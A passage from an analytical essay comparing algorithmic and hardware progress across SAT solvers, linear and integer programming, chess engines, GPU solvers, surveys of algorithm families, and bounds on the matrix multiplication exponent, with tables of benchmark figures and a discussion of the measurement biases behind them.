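| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Any of these three | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Any of these three | | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 80, so software contributed slightly more than hardware by this measure. If a problem counts as solved when any solver in a group solves it, both groups solved 124. The old solvers gain more from pooling because they succeed on different problems from one another. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, though "about equally" would fit the pooled result better.

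The gain from new hardware depends heavily on the solver. The new machine raises the old solvers' pooled total by 37 problems and the new solvers' by 74. The new solvers' gain could hardly have been larger, since it brought their total to 198 of 200. Individual solvers differ even more. On the new machine, Grasp solved 3 more problems and MapleSAT solved 118 more. Within each team, the solver that did worst on the 1999 machine did best on the 2019 one.

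MapleSAT won the 2019 competition, yet on the old computer it solved only 4 more problems than Grasp, a program 23 years older. On the new computer it solved 119 more. Fichte and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they suspect that MapleSAT's data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and its heavy tuning for modern hardware contribute.

The choice of dates and problems also affects the result. MiniSat, a 2008 solver that was on neither team, solved 178 problems on the new machine, so most of the software gain on this set had occurred by 2008. Fichte and colleagues left out more recent competition problems because many were too big for the old computer, but a new solver with plenty of memory should do best on problems of that kind. They also ran a modern operating system on the old machine and compiled old source code with modern compilers, so the experiment largely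 excludes compiler progress from both factors.

Comparing solvers from only two dates can't show whether progress was steady. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes a test of 15 solvers, three from each year from 2016 to 2020, on the same hardware and the same 400 problems. The best solvers hardly improved until 2018, then improved a lot in 2019 and 2020. The problems came from the 2020 competition, which may have favoured the latest entrants a little.

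### Linear and integer programming from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues compared commercial solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020. For each problem, they kept only the fastest time from each era. These are the times of a *virtual best solver*, an imaginary program that always uses the fastest solver for the problem. For linear programs, the fastest time was taken from three products in the old era and five in the new.

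They did not follow a single product because a comparison of its old and new versions would depend heavily on which product they chose. In an earlier benchmark, the three leading solvers had about the same average time, but on individual problems the fastest could be 1,000 times as fast as the slowest. As with Bixby's fastest-of-three timings, a user can get close to the virtual best by running several programs side by side. Huang, Xiao and colleagues note in *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (2026) that most commercial products already contain several methods for linear programs, and that some run them in parallel.

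Taking the best of five programs gives more chances of a lucky fast run than taking the best of three, even if no single program has improved. The new solvers could also use either one core or eight, whichever was faster, while most of the old ones used one. Any speedup from the extra cores counts here as algorithmic progress, though a firm that pays by the core would see a smaller gain.

To measure the hardware factor, Koch and colleagues ran a part of CPLEX that had not changed in twenty years, a simplex method specialised for networks. On the 16 problems listed in Koch's slides, the average time fell from 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III to 56 seconds on a Core i7, a factor of about 20. The 2019 version of CPLEX also took 56 seconds on the i7. With the rest of the i7 busy, the average rose to 121 seconds and the factor dropped to 9.5. The factor of 20 therefore applies to one job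 on an otherwise idle machine. Running eight jobs at once might give 8 × 9.5, or 76 times the old machine's output, if the jobs slowed one another as much as the test load did.

The same hardware factor serves for both kinds of problem, but algorithms improved much more for integer programming:

| | Hardware factor | Algorithmic factor | Total speedup | Algorithm's share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
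| Linear programming | 20 | 9 | 180 | 42% |
| Integer programming | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 57% |

A factor of 50 over twenty years is about 22% a year. For linear programming, Koch and colleagues add that a given method in a given product often did not get faster at all, even though the fastest choice available did.

Both algorithmic factors are *shifted geometric means*. For running times t₁ to tₙ and a shift Δ, the formula is

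$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}(t_i+\Delta)\right)^{1/n}-\Delta$$

An ordinary average of times depends almost entirely on the slowest problems. A geometric mean gives every problem equal weight, including those that take a few milliseconds, where the timing is mostly noise. The shift, which Koch and colleagues set to one second, reduces the weight of these very short problems. Suppose a new program cuts one problem from 0.2 seconds to 0.002 and another from 1,000 seconds to 500. The plain geometric mean of the two speedups is 14, although the program is only twice as fast on the problem that takes nearly all the time. With a shift of one second, the mean time falls from 33.7 seconds to 21.4, a speedup of 1.6.

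Individual speedups vary enormously around the averages. Koch and colleagues list some total speedups, comparing the old solvers on the Pentium III with the new ones on the i7. Integer programming solvers split a problem into cases, and the table includes the number of cases they examined.

| Problem | Total speedup | Seconds, old | Seconds, new | Cases, old | Cases, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
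| nw04 | 33 | 54 | 1.62 | 131 | 24 |
| mas76 | 57 | 198 | 3.50 | 467,454 | 192,719 |
| qiu | 935 | 1,393 | 1.49 | 36,452 | 4,434 |
| cap6000 | 2,680 | 268 | 0.10 | 16,768 | 1 |
| neos1171737 | 43,725 | 116,745 | 2.67 | 28,354 | 1 |

Dividing the total speedups by the hardware factor of 20 gives algorithmic factors from under 2 to about 2,200. The largest gains came where the new solver no longer had to split the problem. An average of 50 is fine for describing the field but nearly useless for predicting how much faster one firm's model will run.

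For very large linear programs, memory matters as much as speed. When one with 29 million variables became public in 2008, no solver could handle it. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days with eight threads, because the data did not fit in memory and CPLEX had to keep them on disk. A later machine with 88 cores and 2 TB of memory solved it in 16.5 hours, 200 times faster. If each thread counts as a core, core-time fell only about 18-fold, and I guess that much of that reduction came from not having to use the disk.

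### Problems the old program never finishes

When the old program hits the time limit, the limit divided by the new program's time gives only a lower bound on the speedup. Statisticians call such data *censored*. Leaving these problems out makes the average speedup too low, because they are mostly the ones on which the new program improved the most.

Five invented problems show how much this can matter:

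| Problem | Old program | New program | True speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 seconds | 50 seconds | 2 |
| B | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 10 |
| C | 10,000 seconds | 200 seconds | 50 |
| D | 12 days | 500 seconds | 2,000 |
| E | 3 years | 1,000 seconds | 100,000 |

The geometric mean of the true speedups is about 180. With a limit of one day, the old program finishes only A, B and C, and the mean over those three is 10. Recording the limit as the time for D and E raises the mean to 27. Some competitions penalise failures by recording a multiple of the limit. Ten times the limit gives a mean of 68, a hundred times gives 172 and a thousand times gives 431. The hundredfold penalty comes close to the true mean, but finding that out requires running the old program for three years.

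Censoring is slight in the linear programming results, since 56 of the 60 problems have both times. It dominates integer programming. Only 105 of 339 problems have both times, and the factor of 50 comes from these. Of the 240 problems in the newest benchmark collection, MIPLIB 2017, the old solvers could not finish 149 within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for those 149. Koch and colleagues calculated what speedup the whole collection would show under different conventions:

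| Time recorded for an unfinished run | Limit of 1 hour | Limit of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

They reject all the larger numbers as inflated, and report the factor of 50 and the count of newly solvable problems separately. Rejecting the 335 seems too strict. It comes from recording the time limit as the old program's time, which can only understate that time. So unlike the rows with penalties, which don't give bounds, 335 is a fair lower bound on the speedup for this collection.

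The collection favours the new solvers, however, because the organisers picked problems that suited the solvers of 2017. According to Koch's slides, a problem qualified only if at least one solver of the time could finish it within four hours and at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more. A collection made in 2001 by the same rule would have contained few problems that the old solvers couldn't finish, and the measured progress would have been smaller. Solver companies have also tuned their products on these collections for years.

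Selecting problems because the old program was slow on them creates a subtler bias. Koch and colleagues cite a comparison of two CPLEX versions in which the newer one was 4.7 times faster over 2,928 problems, but up to 79 times faster on those that were hard for the older one. Some of that contrast is real, but some is luck, because reordering the rows and columns of a problem can greatly change a solver's running time. A list of the old program's slowest runs will include many unlucky ones, and the new program won't usually be unlucky on the same problems.

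Censoring affects small comparisons too. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) compares two versions of an academic solver on 785 problems. The new version solved 19 more, but the average time, including unfinished runs, improved by only 1%. On the problems that both versions solved, the new version examined 17% fewer cases.

Faster hardware would have helped the old integer programming solvers little. They took between 2 and 24 hours on only 14 problems, so a machine 12 times faster would have brought just those 14 within a two-hour limit. The new algorithms made it possible to solve 149 problems that the old solvers could not finish in a day.

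### Converting chess ratings into computing power

A chess engine doesn't succeed or fail on a problem; it plays better or worse. The standard measure is the Elo rating. A lead of d points predicts an average score per game of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points therefore means a score of 76%.

To turn rating points into computing power, an experimenter can let an engine play against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, then halve the time again, and so on. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, did this with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. A public rating list fixed the top of the scale, and the matches supplied the steps below it. These are some of the results:

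| Positions searched per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.09 million | 3,205 |
| 546,000 | 3,097 |
| 136,500 | 2,977 |
| 34,100 | 2,716 |
| 17,100 | 2,439 |
| 8,500 | 2,238 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

Gaining about 200 points took 32 times as much computing at the top of the table but only twice as much near the bottom. The steps are uneven because a few hundred games leave a lot of noise, but the flattening is much larger than the noise.

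This is why the split between hardware and software depends on the year. Hippke found that Stockfish 8 searches about 1,000 positions a second on a 386 from 1989, 6,200 on a Pentium from 1995 and 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999. At 22.5 seconds per move, the table gives ratings of roughly 2,550, 2,980 and 3,250. The first upgrade made the engine 6 times faster and added about 430 points, while the second made it 20 times faster but added only about 270. An analyst who divides rating points between hardware and software will therefore credit hardware with much more in the early period, although hardware improved faster in the later one.

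In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered a prize for an experiment to separate three possible reasons why chess engines have improved: generally better software, bigger computers, and software adapted to bigger computers. Christiano proposed two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds how little computing the new engine needs to equal it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much computing the old engine needs to equal it. If the new engine needs only a hundredth of the computing in the first match, but the old one needs 10,000 times as much in the second, the difference between 100 and 10,000 is due to adaptation.

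Hippke had already done something close to the first match. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated that Stockfish 8 would play at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, on a 486 computer from 1994. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat him. Hippke based the 1994 date on general figures for processor speed. Changing only this hardware conversion, to use Stockfish's own speed on old machines, moved the date to 1997, about nine years before ordinary PC programs reached that level.

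Neither date accounts for the improvements programmers could make if they tried. Nobody tunes a modern engine for a 486, and Hippke thinks that running it unchanged may make it a few times slower than it could be. Christiano notes that the first match therefore understates software progress.

For the second match, Hippke ran Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This is censoring again, because we can tell from the score that Rebel is weaker but can tell little about how much weaker. Hippke then used a closer pair, Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021), described in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Between those years, good desktop processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13. With 8 times as much, it gained 189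 points.

Hippke concluded that hardware explains 30% to 50% of the progress. The range comes entirely from using two estimates of the total gap, 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Games between versions of the same engine exaggerate differences. Since the 189 points attributed to hardware also come from such games, the 631 is probably the fairer comparison, and hardware's share is then 30%. In computing terms, the hardware factor is 8 and the algorithmic factor is 32, so hardware accounts for 38% on a logarithmic scale.

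Two things make these figures harder to interpret. All the games were fast, at 30 seconds or less, and from version 12 on, Stockfish judges positions with a small neural network that first has to be trained on modern computers. The factor of 32 doesn't include the computation used for that training. Christiano wanted to exclude or at least measure such precomputed knowledge, because it can make the returns to human research look larger than they are.

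### New programs on small machines

In both the satisfiability and chess tests, new programs had a smaller advantage over old ones on old machines. The new satisfiability solvers solved 1.8 times as many problems as the old ones on the 1999 computer and 2.4 times as many on the 2019 computer. In chess, Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8's improvement was equivalent to at most two to three orders of magnitude more computing, and found that its lead shrank on machines as slow as a 386, which can examine too few positions for any method to do much.

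Part of this is adaptation in Christiano's sense. Programmers test on the computers they have, so programs paired with machines of the same age have an advantage over the mixed pairs. The gain from better algorithms if hardware stood still is therefore best measured on old machines. In the satisfiability test, that gain is the rise from 87 problems to 124, not the rise from 124 to 198 on the new machine.

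The interaction can't be calculated for integer programming, because the new solvers would not run on the old computer. Koch and colleagues give evidence in both directions. Larger memories let new methods handle models that could not be handled before. But extra cores help mainly by examining more cases at once, and new solvers save time mainly by leaving fewer cases to examine. The old solvers finished 2 of the 339 problems without splitting them into cases, and the new ones finished 25. Extra cores lose most of their benefit on those 25. Better algorithms and better hardware are therefore partly substitutes here, and the interaction could well be below 1.

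### Linear programming on graphics processors

As of 2020, according to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs). These chips perform thousands of simple operations at once, so they are poorly suited to the simplex method, which works step by step. Researchers have since built solvers around a method that suits GPUs. It keeps a trial plan and a trial set of prices for the constraints, and repeatedly adjusts each in response to the other. Each adjustment is little more than multiplying a large matrix of mostly zeros by a list of numbers. This takes little computation, but the method needs a great many adjustments, especially for an accurate answer.

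In *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, Lu and Yang (2025) report tests on 383 linear programs. They ran the GPU solver on an Nvidia H100 and the commercial solver Gurobi on 16 threads of an ordinary Xeon processor. The times below are shifted geometric means with a shift of 10 seconds, and unfinished runs are counted as taking the full time limit. *Presolve* is a preliminary stage that simplifies the problem.

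| Error tolerance | Presolve | GPU method | Gurobi's barrier method | Speedup from the GPU method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | No | 8.6 s | 14.9 s | 1.7 |
| 1 in 100 million | No | 24.8 s | 16.5 s | 0.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Yes | 5.0 s | 4.7 s | 0.9 |
| 1 in 100 million | Yes | 18.1 s | 5.0 s | 0.3 |

The GPU method is faster overall only at the looser tolerance, which gives a rougher answer, and without presolve, which simplifies the problem first. It does better on big problems. With those settings, it was 5.7 times faster on medium-sized problems and 4.6 times faster on the largest.

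These ratios combine a change of method with a change of machine. The H100 can do about 100 times as many double-precision operations per second as the Xeon and move data about 15 times as fast, but it costs far more, as Lu and Yang acknowledge. A speedup of only 1.7 on this machine suggests that the new method is much less efficient than the barrier method and competes only because it can use the GPU. The old methods don't benefit nearly as much from a GPU. Lu and Yang timed the main building blocks on both chips. The GPU's advantage grew steadily with problem size for the matrix multiplication in the new method, but it brought hardly any benefit on average for one of the matrix factorisations that other solvers rely on. The hardware factor for moving from a CPU to a GPU therefore depends on the algorithm.

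Progress on a fixed GPU is easier to interpret. *cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) describes a successor to one of these solvers. In the updated paper, version 0.4.0 runs at 7 to 8 times the speed of the original on the same 383 problems, and at 10 to 11 times its speed on another benchmark of 49 problems. These gains roughly match the factor of 9 that Koch and colleagues found for twenty years of linear programming. But a young method has more obvious improvements left to make, and the original GPU solver was not the best program available for most problems, so the best available time improved by much less. The gains also combine the effects of a better mathematical scheme, tighter GPU code and a new presolve stage, which the paper does not separate.

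Integer programming solvers often have to solve many closely related linear programs, and a GPU can work on them together. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) compares an H100 GPU with a simplex solver on 28 CPU cores across 11 problems. The speedups range from 0.6 (a slowdown) to 1,252, with an arithmetic mean of 139, a median of 15 and a geometric mean of about 12. The ratio of total CPU time to total GPU time is 5.6. Only the geometric mean and the ratio of totals can properly be multiplied by a hardware factor measured on the same problems, and the ratio depends heavily on four slow problems that account for 97% of the total CPU time.

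## Counting operations in theory, from 113 algorithm families to matrix multiplication

Nearly all algorithms have a published bound on the number of operations they need, so one can compare two of them without running either. This is useful because most algorithms have neither the working old program needed for a crossed experiment nor the published record needed for an extrapolated baseline.

Computer scientists usually state this bound for the worst possible input of size n and keep only the fastest-growing term. A sorting method that needs 0.5(n² + n) operations counts as O(n²), read as "order n squared". The factor of 0.5 drops out because it does not depend on n.

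### 113 families from 57 textbooks

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson used such bounds in the first broad survey of algorithmic progress, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*. They chose 11 fields from the courses of 20 leading universities, including cryptography, databases and robotics. For each field, they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed. The resulting 57 textbooks covered 113 *algorithm families*, each a group of algorithms for the same problem. They then used more than 1,137 research papers to date every algorithm that lowered its family's worst-case bound. The average family had only 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm.

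To get a yearly rate, they picked a problem size n and compared the operation counts of a family's first and latest algorithms:

$$\text{yearly rate}=\left(\frac{\text{operations}_{\text{first}}(n)}{\text{operations}_{\text{latest}}(n)}\right)^{1/t}-1$$

Here t is the number of years since the first algorithm, or since 1940 if that algorithm is older. For hardware, they used results from 1978 to 2017 on SPECint, a standard set of test programs. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the survey by Sherry and Thompson, puts the hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold. Over 39 years, that is about 32% a year.

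### One family at two sizes

The maximum subarray problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list that includes negative numbers. The brute-force method of 1977 adds up every run. A list of n numbers has about n² runs with up to n numbers each, so this takes on the order of n³ operations. Kadane's method of 1982 goes through the list once. At each number it calculates the largest sum of any run ending there, which is the larger of the number alone and the number plus the largest sum ending just before it.

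| Date | Operations | At n = 1,000 | At n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | n³ | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ |
| Within two years | n² | 1 million | 10¹² |
| Within two years | n log n | 10,000 | 20 million |
| 1982 | n | 1,000 | 1 million |

The total gain is a million-fold at n = 1,000 and a trillion-fold at n = 1 million. Over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, that averages 39% a year at the smaller size and 93% at the larger.

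All of the gain behind these rates came in the first five years. Measured over those years alone, it would be nearly 1,500% a year at n = 1,000. The bound has not improved since then, and it can't, because any method has to read all n numbers. The average yearly rate therefore falls with every year that passes.

Problem size can also decide whether a family beats hardware. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the bound fell from order n to order log n. That is a gain of 100 at n = 1,000 and 50,000 at n = 1 million, and the second figure happens to match the hardware gain since 1978. The same pattern shows up across the whole survey:

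| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median family's improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

In the median family, algorithms improved faster than hardware only for problem sizes of about 1.06 trillion or more. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, generally because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential-time one, a change that no plausible improvement in hardware can match. For example, arranging items in a search tree so that the average lookup is as short as possible takes exponential time by brute force. In 1971 Knuth reduced this to order n², and in the same year Hu and Tucker solved a version of the problem in order n log n.

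### Why famous cases mislead

In 2010, the US President's science advisers used examples from optimisation to claim that algorithms had improved faster than processors. Sherry and Thompson object that linear solvers may not be typical. Their own survey supports this, since most algorithm families improved more slowly than hardware even at a problem size of n = 1 billion.

Even a little selection can produce a misleading picture. If 14% of families improved transformatively, someone who picks a family at random has a 14% chance of describing one of these, while someone who looks at ten and writes about the best has a 78% chance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* repeats another caution from Grace's survey: problems with good measures of success may also progress faster, so fields with clean data on progress may be untypical.

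Taking families from textbooks weakens this bias but doesn't remove it, because textbook authors like problems that teach something, often a clever algorithm. The survey also counts every family once, however much computing time it uses worldwide. So although about half of the families barely improved, the share of computing time that benefited could be much higher or lower than half.

A problem may show no improvement because its known algorithms already have the best possible growth rate. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* cites related work that found this to be the case for around half of the problems.

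### Constants, worst cases and memory

Algorithms with better growth rates may have larger constants, in which case the bounds would overstate the gains. To check this, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed full step counts from the published pseudocode, because only 11% of the papers gave them. They managed this for the first and last algorithms of 65% of the families. At n = 1 million, the gains with constants were nearly the same as the gains without. This is good evidence for those families, but Sherry and Thompson acknowledge that complicated algorithms are both harder to reconstruct and more likely to have huge constants. Their main example is matrix multiplication.

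A bigger problem with worst-case bounds is that they can miss progress altogether. If a family moves from one exponential algorithm to a faster exponential one, the survey records no improvement, on the grounds that large problems remain out of reach. All known methods for satisfiability are exponential in the worst case, so this rule would show no progress, even though new solvers clearly beat old ones on the same 1999 computer. The standard simplex methods are also exponential in the worst case, but people have used them to solve airline schedules for decades. The inputs people care about are often far easier than the worst ones.

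For the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of stops, worst-case operation counts can far exceed the work needed to solve a particular case. Researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 stops in 136 CPU-years, with some analysis specific to that map. The classic exact method with a worst-case guarantee needs at least 2ⁿ operations for n stops, which for 85,900 stops is a number with more than 25,000 digits.

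Operation counts also treat all operations alike, although fetching a number from main memory can take a hundred times as long as adding it to another. An algorithm that does fewer operations but jumps around in memory may be slower than one that reads its data in order. Sherry and Thompson leave out improvements that only save memory or only spread the work over more processors. They compare their operation counts for algorithms with a hardware index that comes from timing real programs, and so includes the time spent waiting for memory.

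### Accepting approximate answers

The survey covers only exact algorithms. Jeffery Li, Jayson Lynch, Liva Olina and colleagues extended it in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, using 332 approximation algorithms and a list of 118 problems. Only about a fifth of the problems gained substantially. Sixty of the 118 had no approximation algorithms, partly because some problems have yes-or-no answers, which can't be approximated.

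Where approximation does help, the gain can be enormous. Between a quarter and a third of the problems that need exponential time for an exact answer have approximate methods that run in polynomial time. For the travelling salesman problem, one such method guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest possible, in order n³ operations. According to the paper, it handles up to 100,000 stops in minutes. At that size, n³ is 10¹⁵ operations, which would take more than eleven days at a billion operations a second, so the worst-case count overstates the work here too.

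Problem size matters less for approximation algorithms than for exact ones. Across sizes from 1,000 to 1 billion and a range of error tolerances, 85% to 90% of problems showed no noticeable speedup. Changing the size or the tolerance moved only about 10% of problems into a different speed category, because most gains were either negligible or huge at every size tested.

Finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network is one of the few cases in between. With a million points, accepting paths up to two steps too long cuts the number of operations from 10¹⁸ to about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, a factor of roughly 220. The only exact method in the paper's comparison that also needs fewer than n³ operations relies on fast matrix multiplication. With the best exponent now known, 2.25, it needs fewer operations in theory than the approximate method, whose exponent is 2.5, but nobody can run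 it at close to that speed.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n tables of numbers (matrices) by combining each row of the first with each column of the second. That takes n multiplications for each of n² entries, or n³ in all. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n operations that is enough to compute the product, give or take an arbitrarily small margin in the power. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries.

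In 1969 Strassen showed that it is below 3. He cut each matrix into quarters, which the schoolbook method combines with 8 smaller matrix products, and found a way to do it with 7. The trick is to multiply sums of quarters, so that one product serves several parts of the answer. If the first matrix has top quarters A₁₁ and A₁₂ and the second has right-hand quarters B₁₂ and B₂₂, the top right quarter of the answer is

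$$A_{11}(B_{12}-B_{22})+(A_{11}+A_{12})B_{22}=A_{11}B_{12}+A_{12}B_{22}$$

This still uses two products, but both also appear in other quarters of the answer. When the trick is applied again to each smaller product, doubling n multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the exponent is log₂ 7, or about 2.807.

*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) traces the later bounds, and *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) dates the most recent ones. The last column below is the gain over the schoolbook method for 1,000 × 1,000 matrices if all constants are ignored.

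| Date | Result | Exponent | Gain on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | 3.8 |
| 1987 | Strassen's laser method | 2.479 | 37 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 | 74 |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind and academic colleagues | 2.371177 | 77 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 | 168 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 178 |

For over three decades, every improvement refined the laser method, and together they lowered the exponent by less than 0.005. In the most recent, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) reformulated the optimisation problem at the core of the method so that they could solve a larger version. They then refined their solver with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs.

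OpenAI's AI-generated proofs start from polynomials instead. The product of two polynomials with a and b coefficients has a + b − 1 coefficients. To find them, one evaluates both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiplies the pairs of values and fits a polynomial to the results. This takes a + b − 1 multiplications instead of the schoolbook method's ab, and the proofs use this reduction to multiply matrices in fewer operations. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended the October bound to every number system that allows division, and showed that its ingredients could not give anything lower.

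In November OpenAI proved that no other method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that two independent proof-checking programs accepted the formal proof. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) explains that the manuscript also gives a limit for every size n: multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 1,000 that is 2.8 million, while the schoolbook method uses a billion, so the theorem leaves plenty of room for faster programs at practical sizes.

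### Why nobody runs the later algorithms

Sherry and Thompson measure problem size by the number of entries in a matrix, so n = 1 million means a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. By their formula, the best bound for that size improved by about 5.6% a year between 1940 and 2019. If one counts only Strassen's method, the rate is 1.7%. The difference comes from algorithms that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented.

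The 1987 laser method, in Li's account, shows how the constants become so large. The construction has a whole-number setting k. It uses 216ᵏ multiplications to carry out 3 × 4ᵏ⁻¹ separate matrix products, each about as large as multiplying two 5ᵏ × 5ᵏ matrices. The exponent it yields is

$$\log_5 54+\frac{\log_5(4/3)}{k}\approx 2.479+\frac{0.18}{k}$$

With k = 1, the algorithm uses 72 multiplications per 5 × 5 product instead of 125, which gives an exponent of 2.66. Getting within 0.01 of the limiting exponent requires k = 18, and each block then has about 5¹⁸, or 3.8 trillion, rows. Even k = 1 is far from a usable program, because it computes the products only up to an error that shrinks with a parameter, and turning several separate products into one large one takes many more layers of recursion.

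The October proof of the exponent 9/4 is non-constructive, so it contains no algorithm to run. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) quotes it as giving "no competitive finite matrix size". Rafael Pass soon supplied an explicit algorithm with the same exponent in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), but an explicit algorithm isn't necessarily fast on matrices that fit in a computer.

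Suppose, generously, that a new algorithm had the same constant as the old one. If it lowers the exponent by d, it halves the work once nᵈ = 2, which means n = 2^(1/d). A commenter on a blog post by Aaronson (2011) set up this calculation when the exponent had just fallen by 0.003. The same formula covers later improvements:

| Reduction in the exponent | Matrix size at which the work halves |
|---|---|
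| 0.003 (announced by 2011) | about 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.000162 (August 2026) | about 10¹,⁸⁵⁸ |
| 0.121 (from 2.371177 to 2.25) | about 305 |

There are far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so the first two improvements could never matter in practice, even with perfect constants. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the August bound by a further 0.00001776, which would halve the work for matrices with about 10¹⁶,⁹⁵⁰ rows. By contrast, the drop to 2.25 would pay off at ordinary sizes with equal constants, but no algorithm yet has a constant anywhere near small enough.

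### Where Strassen's method starts to pay

Strassen's method is simple enough to estimate by hand. Multiplying two n × n matrices the schoolbook way takes n³ multiplications and n³ − n² additions. One step of Strassen's method replaces this with 7 products of half the size and 18 additions or subtractions of quarter matrices. Counting every operation equally, the totals are

$$\text{schoolbook: } 2n^3-n^2\qquad\qquad\text{one Strassen step: } \tfrac{7}{4}n^3+\tfrac{11}{4}n^2$$

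The Strassen step needs fewer operations than standard multiplication when n is above 15. By this count, it should be worth using for almost any matrix that people would multiply by computer.

The count is misleading because the additions are slow. A good multiplication program loads a small block of numbers into the processor's fast memory and uses each one many times. Adding two large matrices uses each number once, so the processor mostly waits for main memory. Suppose each of these additions takes r times as long as an operation inside a matrix product. Ignoring small terms, the Strassen step saves time only when n exceeds 18r. With r = 50, which is plausible for a modern processor, the threshold is 900, and with r = 100 it is 1,800.

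Above the threshold, the gain grows slowly. With r = 50 and n = 10,000, the trick is worth applying at four levels, down to blocks of 625 rows, which makes the whole computation about 1.4 times faster than the schoolbook method. From the ratio of the two asymptotic bounds, n³ / n^2.807, one would expect it to be 5.9 times faster.

Faster chips can make this worse. If a new processor doubles arithmetic speed but not memory speed, r doubles and so does the threshold. Graphics processors have gone further in this direction, with circuits that multiply small blocks in the schoolbook way. Strassen's algorithmic factor can therefore shrink as hardware improves, which is an interaction below 1.

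### Small schemes found by AI

Another way to improve on Strassen is to find a better recipe for matrices of a small fixed size and apply it repeatedly, as he did with 2 × 2. His recipe, applied twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2022 AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program that treats the search as a game, found a recipe that needs 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and not for ordinary numbers. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers. Users of the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* confirmed with computer algebra that its formulas give the right product.

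Human researchers already had a better method for large matrices. Isaac Grosof, commenting on Aaronson's *Postdocs, matrix multiplication, and WSJ*, points to Smirnov's scheme for multiplying a 3 × 3 matrix by a 3 × 6 one. Grosof calls it the best known scheme that isn't "galactic", a term for algorithms that are faster only on impossibly large inputs.

| Scheme | Multiplications | Schoolbook | Exponent | Size at which it halves Strassen's count |
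|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, 2 × 2 | 7 | 8 | 2.807 | |
| AlphaEvolve, 4 × 4, complex numbers | 48 | 64 | 2.792 | about 10²⁰ |
| AlphaTensor, 4 × 4, modulo 2 | 47 | 64 | 2.777 | about 10¹⁰ |
| Smirnov, 3 × 3 by 3 × 6 | 40 | 54 | 2.774 | about 10⁹ |

A matrix with 10⁹ rows and columns has 10¹⁸ entries and would fill about 8 million terabytes. At the sizes people use, only the first few levels of recursion matter. Replacing two levels of Strassen's method with AlphaEvolve's scheme saves one multiplication in 49, or 2%. The gain can be no larger than this because the new scheme also has to add matrices, and those additions are the slow part. A few more additions, or slightly less efficient movement of blocks through memory, would cancel the saving. The AI results of 2026 have lowered the exponent much further, but none of them provides a method for small matrices that would give a larger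 saving at these sizes.

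## The first estimates for AI training, 2020 to 2024

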